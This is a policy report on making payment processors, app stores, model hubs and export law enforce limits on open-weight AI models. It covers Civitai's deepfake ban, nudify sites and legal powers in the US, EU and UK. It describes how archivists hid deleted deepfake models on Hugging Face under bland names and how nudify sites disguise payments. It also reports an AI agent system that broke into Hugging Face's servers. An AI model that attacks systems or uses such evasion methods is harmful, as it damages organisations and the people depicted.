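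Civitai tried to satisfy payment processors with stricter rules. In April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, and stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. Its card processor still decided to leave. On 20 May Civitai told users that card payments would stop on the 23rd, but the processor left a day early without warning. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) explains that it could not just undo the April rules, because processors that specialise in risky businesses would not talk to it without those rules.

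Those specialists also wanted further restrictions. On 22 May Civitai banned all models and images of real people, and its *Policy Update* (2025) calls the ban a requirement that it had to meet that week to continue the talks. The announcement also cites new laws, including the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed. Payment pressure was therefore probably not the only cause, but it best explains the deadline.

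The ban covered innocent pictures as well as sexual ones, and even fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford played him. The Oxford Internet Institute expected the ban to remove all 35,000 deepfake models its researchers had studied, according to *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. 404 Media reported that Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, later found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people.

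Even so, the main site did not get card payments back. Civitai turned to gift cards and cryptocurrency, and the number of people buying Buzz fell 53 per cent, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October it made Civitai Green, until then a filtered view of the site, a separate platform that takes cards through Stripe and allows only non-sexual content. The original site still allowed sexual content but did not take cards. Losing card payments hurt Civitai badly but did not close it. The company also announced plans for software that would let anyone run their own version of Civitai, which would be much harder for a payment company to influence.

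Pressure from payment processors also affected at least one of Civitai's competitors. Many Civitai users moved their models to Tensor.Art, a similar commercial site, but a couple of months later, in July, it restricted pornographic and celebrity models too. Tensor.Art called the measure temporary and blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

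### Where the banned models went

Civitai users began organising an archive on Discord in May, before the site banned content depicting real people. When Civitai announced the ban, it gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and the archivists sped up. Hundreds of people joined the Discord channel, and some shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media found more than 5,000 copies on Hugging Face, equal to about a tenth of the minimum number of models that Civitai deleted. There may have been more copies elsewhere.

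The archivists gave the models bland names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not reveal them. To find a model, users entered its old name, its old Civitai address or its SHA-256 hash on a separate website, which linked to the copy on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face could probably have found many of these models with little effort. If the archive could match copies to the hashes that Civitai had recorded, the files were presumably unaltered, and Hugging Face could have checked uploads against the same hashes. Civitai would have had to share its list, and Hugging Face would have had to decide to block the models.

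Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. A spokesperson later told Transformer that staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules, and invited people to report it. But the models that 404 Media had reported were still online more than a week later, and Hugging Face removed only some of those Transformer sent it. Neither outlet reports that payment companies pressured Hugging Face, and a lack of such pressure may be one reason it acted so differently from Civitai.

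A year later, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight hubs for image models that their developers advertised for uses the hubs prohibit or restrict. It found 23,947, including 10,678 on Civitai. These uses include lawful pornography and copyright infringement as well as deepfakes, and only 935 of the models imitated real people. That small number is consistent with the ban making such models harder to find, but the search relied on revealing keywords and would have missed a model with an uninformative name such as "Test model".

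Wang and colleagues also found that 12 per cent of the models, or about 2,900, were still available after their original hub had banned them. They were available mainly through CivArchive, a site with no content policy that lists models and links to copies on other platforms. CivArchive gained many models on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules.

Some of the activity may have moved to 4chan. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that posts sharing models, guides and other tools rose briefly there in July and August. The rise came two months after the ban, so the evidence that the ban caused it is fairly weak. In one exchange, a user said that a respected maker of deepfake LoRAs shared them only by torrent because he was American. If so, fear of the law changed how he distributed his models but did not stop him from distributing them.

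### Websites that undress people

"Nudify" services turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude image or video. Many build on open image models such as Stable Diffusion, which makes them one of the largest groups of harmful applications that depend on published weights.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 such websites in March 2026, with a combined 40 million visitors a month. This total overstates the number of abusers because it includes visitors to face-swap and photo-editing sites that also have innocent uses. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. That was 4 per cent more than six months earlier, so the campaigns against these sites had not reduced their overall traffic.

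Lakatos reviewed 85 nudify sites in an earlier investigation, *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. The table shows which outside services the two larger studies found.

| Service | Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 181 sites | Lakatos, 85 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting or delivery | Cloudflare on 104, Vercel on 28 | Amazon or Cloudflare on 62 |
| Sign-in | Not counted | Google on 53 |
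| Payment | Signs of Square on 39, Stripe on at least 25, PayPal on 20, cryptocurrency on 24 | PayPal, Coinbase, Mercuryo and Telegram on some |

The payment figures in the 181-site study are based on names or code found on each site, and the researchers did not check that every option worked. They examined 28 sites more closely and found that card payments often went through a cryptocurrency company. The customer sees an ordinary card form, but the site receives cryptocurrency, so the card company may have trouble telling what the customer bought. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, the messaging app Telegram's currency, which users can buy through Apple or Google. Another site recruited "dealers" to take customers' money through personal accounts on services such as Venmo and pass it on.

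Other sites lie about what they sell. CBS News reported that Clothoff, one of the best-known nudify sites, and others sent payments through fake shops that claimed to sell flowers or photography lessons. Civitai was a known company that negotiated openly with its processors, but a payment company has to investigate much more to catch a merchant that hides its business. It may also have to start again when the same people open another fake shop.

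Cloudflare serves more than half of the 181 sites, so it could disrupt many of them at once. But the Institute for Strategic Dialogue warns that the sites' standard software makes it easy to move to another provider. Some operators also run several sites at a time, so they can keep selling if they lose one.

### Apps that left the stores and apps that came back

In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could create sexualised images of women without their consent (Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026)). Apple said it removed 28 apps and restored two after revisions, but the researchers counted only 24 removals, according to Particle's *Apple and Google Begin Removing AI ‘Nudify’ Apps*. Google removed more than two dozen apps.

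Even after these removals, such apps were easy to find. *Dangerous by Design*, published by the Tech Transparency Project in April, tested the first ten results for each of seven search terms, including "nudify" and "face swap". It found that 18 of 46 apps from Apple's store and 20 of 49 from Google's could undress women in images. Both stores had also run advertisements for some of the apps. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google seven.

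Some developers changed their apps to stay in the stores. Three apps from the January report reappeared in Google's search results in April. Two of them had stopped producing nudes but still put women in bikinis, which the Tech Transparency Project considers a breach of Google's rule against degrading people. The developer of another app said he had not known that Grok, the closed model it used, would produce such images, and tightened its settings. Store rules can therefore change what an app does even when the model behind it stays the same. But these apps are imperfect evidence about open weights because the report does not identify the models most of them used.

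By contrast, Offlimits' *10 Nudify websites examined* (2025) found no apps specifically aimed at making nudes in either store in an earlier search, in November 2025, and concluded that the stores had apparently banned them successfully. The two results are compatible if developers had stopped advertising the feature but not removed it. A reviewer can reject an app called "Undress AI" based on its description, but has to test a photo editor to find out that it will undress someone.

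The stores seem to have improved later in 2026. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched them using common terms, it still found nudify apps in March but found none in June. Some apps may have remained under less obvious names. In *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane also describes YouTube tutorials for installing modified "Undress AI" apps from outside the stores, though he did not test whether the instructions worked.

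### What an app removal leaves in place

A case in South Korea shows the difference between an app and a model more clearly. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app from the country's Apple and Google stores after the privacy regulator raised concerns about how it handled personal data. People who already had the app could keep using it, and DeepSeek's website still worked. The app returned in late April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy terms.

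The weights of DeepSeek's R1 were available on Hugging Face throughout, and anyone in South Korea could download them or use a version that another company hosted. This was compatible with the regulator's aim of protecting users' data, because someone who runs R1 on their own computer doesn't send DeepSeek any data. But a government that wanted to keep people from using R1 would have achieved very little by removing the app.

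Payment companies and app stores can mainly limit products that are public, paid for and aimed at consumers. They have no leverage over people who make deepfakes for each other for free. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a 4chan board where users post photos of people and ask others to make sexual images of them. It identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos in 41 days from late January 2026. It estimates that models from the Stable Diffusion family produced about 43 per cent of the images, and that the open model Wan produced two-thirds of the videos.

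According to Cui and colleagues, one common image model needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and a version of Wan needs 24, which the best home graphics cards have. People with that equipment can run the models without an app or a payment account. More than half of the images and videos showed people who were not celebrities, so free tools do not mainly harm the famous. Payment processors and app stores are even less able to stop a group that uses an open model to break into a company's network, because the group has no customers and may never show anyone what it built.

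A government could instead put pressure on the laboratory that publishes the weights. For example, payment processors could refuse to handle sales for any laboratory that releases a model above the limit, and app stores could drop its app. This might deter a company that wants foreign subscribers, if it knew the consequence before publishing. It would be less of a threat to a Chinese laboratory whose customers pay through Alipay and use Chinese app stores, and it would not deter someone who publishes stolen weights.

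### Should payment companies decide what people can buy?

The main objection is that a few financial companies should not decide which lawful speech can earn money. In a July 2025 dispute over video games, for example, an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, asked payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games depicting rape and incest. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, then banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many games. A smaller store, itch.io, hid all its adult works from search, including ones unrelated to the complaint, while it reviewed them.

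Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required the restrictions. Valve replied that Mastercard had not dealt with it directly, but that processors and banks had cited Mastercard's rule about damage to its goodwill. As a result, no one clearly accepted responsibility to the developers whose games were removed. Civitai's users had a similar problem, because they could see its new rules but not the terms its payment partners had set. Civitai's ban also removed models of Vladimir Putin, which people could have used for satire.

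Payment companies do not enforce such rules consistently either. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reports that Stripe refused to serve the adult industry while processing payments for sites that people used to make sexual images of others without consent. Lawful businesses may be easier to exclude because they describe their work honestly.

American policy has also turned against some of these refusals, which critics call "debanking". In August 2025, President Trump ordered banking regulators to remove reputational risk from their guidance. In the order, he criticised financial companies that deny service because they object politically to a customer's lawful business. A processor that dropped a laboratory only for publishing lawful weights could face that accusation. It could defend its refusal much more easily if a law prohibited the release.

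Defenders of payment rules reply that merchants already agree to rules of conduct when they accept cards. Since 2021, for example, Mastercard has required adult sites to check the age and consent of people in their videos. This is a good argument for restricting nonconsensual sexual images of real people, because there is a clear victim and a merchant can ask for proof of consent. It is weaker when a rule is meant to protect a card company's reputation, since a merchant can't know in advance what will damage it.

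A release limit would also require someone to judge what a model can do, and payment companies have no particular ability to do this. A regulator could give processors a list of restricted models and the companies selling access to them, with a way to appeal. Without such a list, a cautious processor might refuse any business that lets users share models. Civitai says its trouble with processors already came partly from "the very nature of open AI model sharing", which made even specialist processors nervous.

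## Which legal powers could make intermediaries enforce a limit?

Payment companies, hubs and hosts could all work from a regulator's list of restricted models, but a law would first have to create the list and require them to follow it. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have no such law, but each has powers over exports, product safety or sexual images that a government might try to extend to restricted models.

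### The American exclusion for published information

Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, excludes most "published" software and technology from export control. Posting something on a public website counts as publishing it if people are free to pass it on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order to Anthropic, links the exclusion to the First Amendment value of free access to information.

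A developer can therefore take weights outside export control by posting them publicly. This favours the least cautious kind of release, because a laboratory that shares weights only with approved researchers, on terms that forbid redistribution, probably hasn't published them in this sense and would still be subject to a control on them.

BIS's order to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Harvard Law Review, it is doubtful that answering a foreigner's prompts exports the model, since the user never sees the weights, but access to the weights is probably a release of technology. If so, export law is much better suited to controlling private transfers of weights than use of hosted models. BIS could also send such a letter to a developer that was about to publish weights, but the developer might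 argue that publication would end BIS's authority over them.

According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of chips. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 the next day.

### The weight control that exempted open weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a general control on model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The new category, 4E091, covered only certain advanced closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

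The rule exempted open weights, as well as closed models above the threshold that were less powerful than the best open one, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. If a laboratory published a model stronger than a controlled one, the control on the weaker model would have lapsed. There is little point in controlling a model when anyone can download a better one, but the rule did nothing to stop laboratories from publishing the better one. Gomes objects that the exemption left most open development outside the control.

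The rule came close to requiring compute providers to ask customers about weights. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces a new "red flag" (warning sign) for cloud companies that help certain foreign customers train a model covered by 4E091. A provider could be aiding a violation if the customer then exported the weights without a licence. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised providers to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. But a customer who planned to publish the weights could have answered that open weights were exempt.

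Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department said in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, by the law firm Akin. The rule was still in the regulations, which left companies to judge the risk of ignoring it, as the law firm Pillsbury notes.

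BIS formally repealed the weight control in November 2026, in the same rule that created section 744.24. In that rule, BIS acknowledges that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). There is therefore no record of how well a control on weights works. The repeal also removed an accompanying "foreign direct product" rule, National Law Review reports. Such rules extend American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, and this one could have covered closed weights trained on advanced chips in other countries.

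### How an export rule could reach a hub

BIS could narrow the exclusion for published information, as it already does in two areas. Some published encryption software remains subject to export rules. In 2020 the Commerce Department extended the rules to files that can be loaded directly into a 3D printer or milling machine to make a gun, even if they are on the public internet. A third exception could cover the weights of models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

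Hubs and hosts would then face an existing rule, General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, use or otherwise service a controlled item knowing that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur. For weights, these are the activities of payment processors, hubs and inference hosts. Akin reports that BIS issued guidance in May 2025 on applying the rule to Chinese advanced chips.

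The prohibition depends on knowledge, which includes awareness of a high probability. A hub that received a regulator's notice about a particular file would have to remove it or risk prosecution, but it would usually not know if its servers held an unlabelled, fine-tuned copy. The rule would also be largely unenforceable in practice against foreign hubs such as ModelScope, even if BIS claimed authority over the file.

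Export law restricts access by foreigners, so an American hub could in theory keep serving a restricted model to verified Americans, but it would probably remove the model for everyone, as Anthropic did when it couldn't check nationality.

### Powers over foreign models

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the president separate powers over transactions with foreigners. A 2019 order used them to let the Commerce Department block technology from "foreign adversaries", and in 2024 Commerce used this authority to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. According to Harvard Law Review, the order is a poor basis for restricting Anthropic, because its purpose was to control imports. The order is better suited to restricting a Chinese model on an American hub.

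However, IEEPA does not let the president restrict trade in "informational materials", an exception known as the Berman Amendment. Federal judges relied on it in 2020 to block orders against TikTok. Whether weights count as informational materials is unsettled. The statute behind BIS's export controls has no such exception.

Congress can impose duties on intermediaries directly. In 2024, it prohibited app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok unless the app's Chinese owner sold it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per American user. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores within a day of the deadline, but restored it in February after the government assured them that it would not enforce the law.

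The Supreme Court's reasoning would be hard to apply to open weights. It relied on the risk that China could collect data on 170 million American users, but someone can run downloaded weights on an American server without sending the developer any data. Congress would need a different justification, such as the harm users could do with the model, which would apply equally to an American model.

### Is a file of weights speech?

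Any American release limit would face a First Amendment challenge, and the closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him in 1999. It held that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expressive, and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. The scheme gave officials too much discretion and did not assure applicants of a prompt decision or court review. The ruling is not binding, because the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

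Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, won a more lasting ruling from the Sixth Circuit in 2000. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also said the government could consider what the code does, and it sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the rules were lawful.

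In 2001, the Second Circuit gave more weight to what code does. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted a program that decrypts DVDs. The court accepted that code is speech, even in a form that normally only computers read. But it upheld an order barring him from posting the program or knowingly linking to it, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock films, not any idea it expressed.

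The 3D-printed gun cases did not settle whether gun-printing files are protected speech. In 2013 the State Department told the company Defense Distributed to take down files for printing a pistol, after people had downloaded them about 100,000 times. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued, without deciding the speech question. In a 2018 settlement the government agreed to allow publication, but a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change at the request of several states. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against the rules that moved control of these files to the Commerce Department, because Congress had barred courts from reviewing that kind of decision. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might therefore be able to add model weights to its rules quickly, with little risk of a procedural challenge, though developers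 could still bring a constitutional one.

Weights fit these precedents awkwardly because nobody can read 750 billion numbers to learn how something works, as programmers do with source code. A government lawyer could compare weights to the gun files, which are mainly instructions for a machine. A developer could reply that the court in Corley's case protected code that people don't ordinarily read, that researchers share weights as scientific results, and that a language model produces text. The most likely outcome is probably that courts give weights some protection, but allow more regulation of what weights can do than of any ideas they convey.

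Under the test in Corley's case, the government would have to show that a limit serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not burden much more speech than necessary. A limit based on a model's measured ability to break into networks has a much better chance of passing than one based on its political answers. But a court may ask what an American limit achieves if people can download comparable weights from China.

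A rule that lets officials refuse publication on vague national security grounds, with no deadline, would have the same defects that the Ninth Circuit panel found in Bernstein's case. A rule with a published threshold, a deadline of perhaps 30 days and a quick appeal to a judge would be easier to defend.

A government can't avoid these questions by pressuring intermediaries informally. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the National Rifle Association could sue a New York financial regulator who had allegedly pressured insurers to stop doing business with the group because of its political advocacy. Officials who threatened a model hub's bank because the hub hosted lawful weights could face a similar claim, though they could still try persuasion.

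### American immunity for hosts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of somebody else's content. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. A hub can therefore usually refuse a model with little risk of a lawsuit, and someone harmed by an uploaded model would struggle to sue the hub for hosting it.

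Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions, so it would not protect a hub that knowingly broke an export rule. It also does not cover content that a service helped to create. A hub that makes its own quantised version of a model has a weaker claim to immunity than one that only stores the uploader's file. An inference host's claim may be weaker still, because its own machines produce the answers.

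Congress has already added one takedown duty through the Take It Down Act, which since May 2026 has required many platforms to remove, within 48 hours of a valid request, sexual images posted without the subject's consent. The Act does not require platforms to remove the models that make such images.

### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The EU has the most direct legal power over a release. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before doing so, the Commission can evaluate the model and discuss possible measures with the provider. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers for not complying, by up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

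Publishing the weights does not exempt a model from this power. The Act also presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk, which brings stricter duties. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the repealed American control. Kimi K2 was probably below the Act's threshold, at about 3 × 10^24 operations.

But Article 93 binds the provider, which is generally the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a developer that uploads a model to somebody else's repository is still the provider, not the repository's owner. A French laboratory would have to obey an order to withdraw its model, but a Chinese laboratory with no assets in Europe might ignore one, and the Commission couldn't use Article 93 to make Hugging Face remove the model instead.

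A recall would also leave other people's copies in circulation. Those copies would fall mainly under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries. It protects a host from liability for users' illegal content if the host doesn't know about the content or removes it quickly after finding out. It also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store. The AI Act leaves these protections in place.

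Suppose the Commission orders a laboratory to withdraw a model, and the laboratory deletes its repository. Hundreds of other users still have copies on the same hub:

1. A researcher sends the hub a notice that identifies one of the copies.
2. The hub has to decide whether the copy is illegal content, which the DSA defines as information that does not comply with EU or national law.
3. The notice gives the hub legal knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.
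4. If the hub removes the copy, it must give the uploader its reasons.

The second step is the main difficulty. The Commission addressed its order to the laboratory, so it isn't obvious that someone else who reposts the weights breaks any law. An unaltered copy might be a fairly clear case, but a fine-tuned one would require technical and legal analysis. The EU could fix this by banning anyone from distributing a model after the Commission has ordered its withdrawal. A hub would then know how to treat an exact copy, though not necessarily a disguised one.

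### The EU ban on generating intimate images

The AI Act's ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 gives hosts clearer grounds to act, because it prohibits a kind of product for everyone. It covers systems that lack adequate safeguards against producing child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images. A company that breaks one of the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

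The ban covers AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from the models inside them. A Hugging Face Space that lets visitors upload a photo and digitally undress the person in it has an interface and is clearly a system. A LoRA posted as a bare file may be only a component. A notice about the Space would therefore be easier for Hugging Face to act on than one about the LoRA, but the LoRA can keep circulating after the Space is gone.

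### Weights as contraband in Britain

The UK went further with section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator". The term means a thing made or adapted for creating, or helping to create, child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the definition should cover model weights and LoRAs made or adapted for that purpose. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

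Possession is the important addition because this offence applies to a file on a home computer. Every other measure discussed so far stops working once someone has downloaded the weights and runs them privately.

The offence depends on what something was made or adapted for. It probably does not cover a general image model that can produce abuse images if the developer built it for ordinary use, but it does cover a version fine-tuned on abuse images. A release limit would need a different test, because a model that is dangerously good at hacking may have been trained only to write good software. If Parliament criminalised possession based on capability alone, many people could have an illegal model with no way of knowing it.

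Even a narrow offence needs exceptions. People who did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the item was have a defence, as do people investigating crime. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* adds that ministers can permit organisations to possess generators of this material for testing. Researchers studying restricted weights would need a similar exception.

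The law treats hosts more leniently than other suppliers. An internet service commits no offence by storing a user's generator if it did not know what the file was when the user provided it and removes it promptly after finding out. An ordinary supplier loses the defence of ignorance if it had cause for suspicion, but a host loses its exemption only if it knows what the file is. A hub might therefore carry a file with a suggestive name without committing the offence, at least until someone reports it. The exemption covers only storage, so a company that also runs the model for users may be supplying a service and would then have to rely on the narrower defence. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is guilty too.

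The offence was probably not yet in force in late 2026. The Act became law on 29 April, but section 255 lets ministers decide when most of it takes effect. The law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that only certain provisions started on 29 June. The official online text still marks section 72 as not yet in force ("prospective"), though it can be out of date. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force* includes "image generators" in its list but doesn't make clear which offence it means.

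The Act contains a separate offence for nudification tools. According to Mondaq's *Online Safety Regime Extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*, it covers people who make, adapt, supply or offer to supply such a tool. That list does not include possession, so the offence works less like a contraband law.

### What each duty would make a cautious hub do

A legislature could require a hub to act when notified of a restricted model or to screen models before publication, or it could make the hub liable for every restricted model it carries, even without fault. How a hub tried to avoid penalties would probably depend partly on how much it earns from each model. Hugging Face, with $150 million in annual revenue and about 3 million models, earns an average of $50 per model a year, and most obscure uploads presumably bring in much less.

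| Duty | When the hub is liable | What a cautious hub does |
|---|---|---|
| Act on notice | It learns of a restricted model and leaves it up | Removes reported models quickly and avoids looking for others |
| Screen before publication | It skips or botches a required check | Delays uploads, runs the required checks and keeps records |
| Strict liability | It carries a restricted model, even unknowingly | Accepts models only from developers it trusts |

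If a hub has a legal duty to act on notices, an hour of a reviewer's time could easily cost more than the reported model earns the hub in a year. The hub will usually save money by removing the model without examining it, unless wrongful removal also carries a penalty. But it has little reason to search for further copies, since it would have to act on any it found. A notice also comes after the model has been published. If a hub took the full 48 hours that the Take It Down Act allows for removing images, someone with a 1-gigabit connection could download GLM-5.4 about 14 times.

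Of the three, only a screening duty directly requires a hub to act before strangers can download the weights. The hub would probably carry out few checks beyond those the law specifies, so the result would depend on how good those checks are. Comparing uploads with a regulator's hashes and fingerprints is cheap enough to require for every model, but testing each upload's capabilities, at around $576 per upload, is too expensive.

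European law would also constrain a screening duty. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a copyright rule that in effect makes large platforms filter uploads, but only because they don't have to block material if they would need to assess independently whether it is illegal. By that reasoning, the EU could probably require a hub to block listed files, but it would be much harder to justify requiring the hub to judge whether an unfamiliar model is too dangerous.

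Strict liability gives a hub the strongest incentive to prevent publication, but not necessarily to test models. Suppose the hub pays $1 million for each restricted model it carries, and one upload in 6,000 is restricted, as in the earlier example of 500 derivatives among 3 million models. The expected penalty is then about $167 per upload, more than three times the average revenue. A capability test costs even more, so the cheapest response is to refuse unknown uploaders.

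The US Supreme Court rejected a similar rule for bookshops in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it a crime for a bookseller to have an obscene book in the shop, even if the bookseller didn't know what the book contained. The court reasoned that booksellers would stock only books they had inspected, which would keep lawful books from the public as well. If weights count as speech, a hub could make the same argument, and it has far more to inspect than a bookseller.

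A legislature could combine the first two duties. A hub would have to compare every upload with a regulator's list and act quickly on notices about anything the comparison missed, but it would face no penalty for honest errors. It would also need protection when its own tests found something suspicious, so that it would not be worse off for having tested.

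## What would enforcement through intermediaries cost openness?

The limit itself takes away public access to a few dangerous models. Enforcing it through hubs, hosts and compute providers can also make people lose files, privacy, money or a choice of supplier, even if they never wanted a restricted model. Even a hub that faces no penalty for honest errors will make some, and these will hurt people with harmless models.

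### Harmless models and small developers

The number of lawful models that disappear will depend on how carefully regulators and hubs identify the restricted ones. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models when it banned depictions of real people, but that count includes both harmless and abusive models. Copyright takedowns give a better idea of how often a notice is wrong. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample drawn from 108 million automated requests, nearly all of which asked Google to remove links from its search results. About 4 per cent of requests pointed to material that clearly did not match the work the sender wanted to protect, and nearly 30 per cent were questionable in some way.

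A regulator would probably check its notices more carefully than a film studio's software does. But a fine-tuned model is much harder to recognise than a film, and even an accurate fingerprint test produces mostly false alarms when restricted models are rare.

Compliance costs fall hardest on people who publish many small models. A $576 capability test is a negligible expense for a laboratory that spent millions of dollars on training. A hobbyist who posts ten fine-tuned versions of another developer's model would owe $5,760 if the hub passed the cost on, and would probably stop posting. Testing only one upload in a hundred reduces the average to about $6 per upload, but the hobbyist may still have to declare how much compute went into the original model, a figure its developer may never have disclosed.

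An exemption for weaker models would remove most of this burden. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorses the idea in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights. He cites industry proposals to test the most capable models and exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. A hub would still need to recognise which uploads qualify, and someone uploading stolen weights would also claim the exemption.

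### When a hosted model refuses to help

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's servers, and staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what it had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines, and the analysis took hours instead of days. This also kept the attack data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

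The incident is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can block a legitimate defender during an investigation. It is weaker evidence that defenders need unrestricted weights, because the commercial providers could have given verified security staff access instead. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a capable model ready that they can run themselves. A release limit would have hindered the investigation only if it had covered GLM-5.2.

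The attacker did not need open weights either. According to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*, OpenAI later traced the intrusion to two of its own models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Nvidia and 36 other companies responded by starting an initiative to share open models and security tools, so that defenders would not depend on a single vendor.

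That dependence can do harm even when no safeguard is involved. When Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide in June, every customer lost access at once. Security researchers and executives asked the Commerce Secretary to reverse the order, according to Telecom Live's *Tech CEOs, security researchers send letter to US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*. A company that had downloaded comparable weights could have kept working. The developer's ability to switch off a closed model lets a government control it, but also means that customers cannot fully rely on it.

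### Names, records and confidential data

Identity checks would end anonymous publication on any hub that applied them to everyone. Most well-known laboratories would lose nothing, because they already publish under their own names. The checks would hurt people with a reason to stay anonymous, some of whom do useful work. For example, the anonymous group that accused Huawei of copying an Alibaba model might have stayed silent if it had been required to identify itself, and its accusation at least led others to examine the question.

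A hub would also have to store the identity records safely. The July intruder obtained credentials and some internal datasets, and when Hugging Face disclosed the breach it was still checking whether customer data was affected. With 18 million users, Hugging Face would be an attractive target if it held copies of their passports. It could keep far fewer records by checking only people who publish models above a threshold, who might number a few dozen. But a thief who gave stolen weights a bland name would avoid that check, so identity checks would catch the thief only if they covered everyone.

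At compute providers, customers lose privacy, because section 744.24 can lead a data centre to tell its chip supplier who owns its customers. Some of those customers compete with each other, and a supplier such as Nvidia also invests in AI companies, so ownership details can be commercially sensitive even when they reveal no wrongdoing.

Open weights also protect privacy by letting people keep their data on their own machines. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate professional uses of open weights. The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) gives data control and local hosting as reasons for companies to adopt open models.

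DeepSeek's new framework shows what these users could lose. Inc. Russia notes that DeepSeek will assess access through its website and API separately from the release of weights, so it could sell access to a model without releasing its weights. A bank willing to send its data to DeepSeek would lose little, but one that must keep data on its own servers would have to use another developer's model or an older one.

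### Research without the weights

Independent researchers need weights to examine a model's internal calculations, to alter the model, and to repeat an experiment after the developer retires that version. For example, the tests for tracing modified models came from researchers who could download and change open models. Outsiders can usually study only the answers of a hosted model, and the developer can forbid even that in its terms of service.

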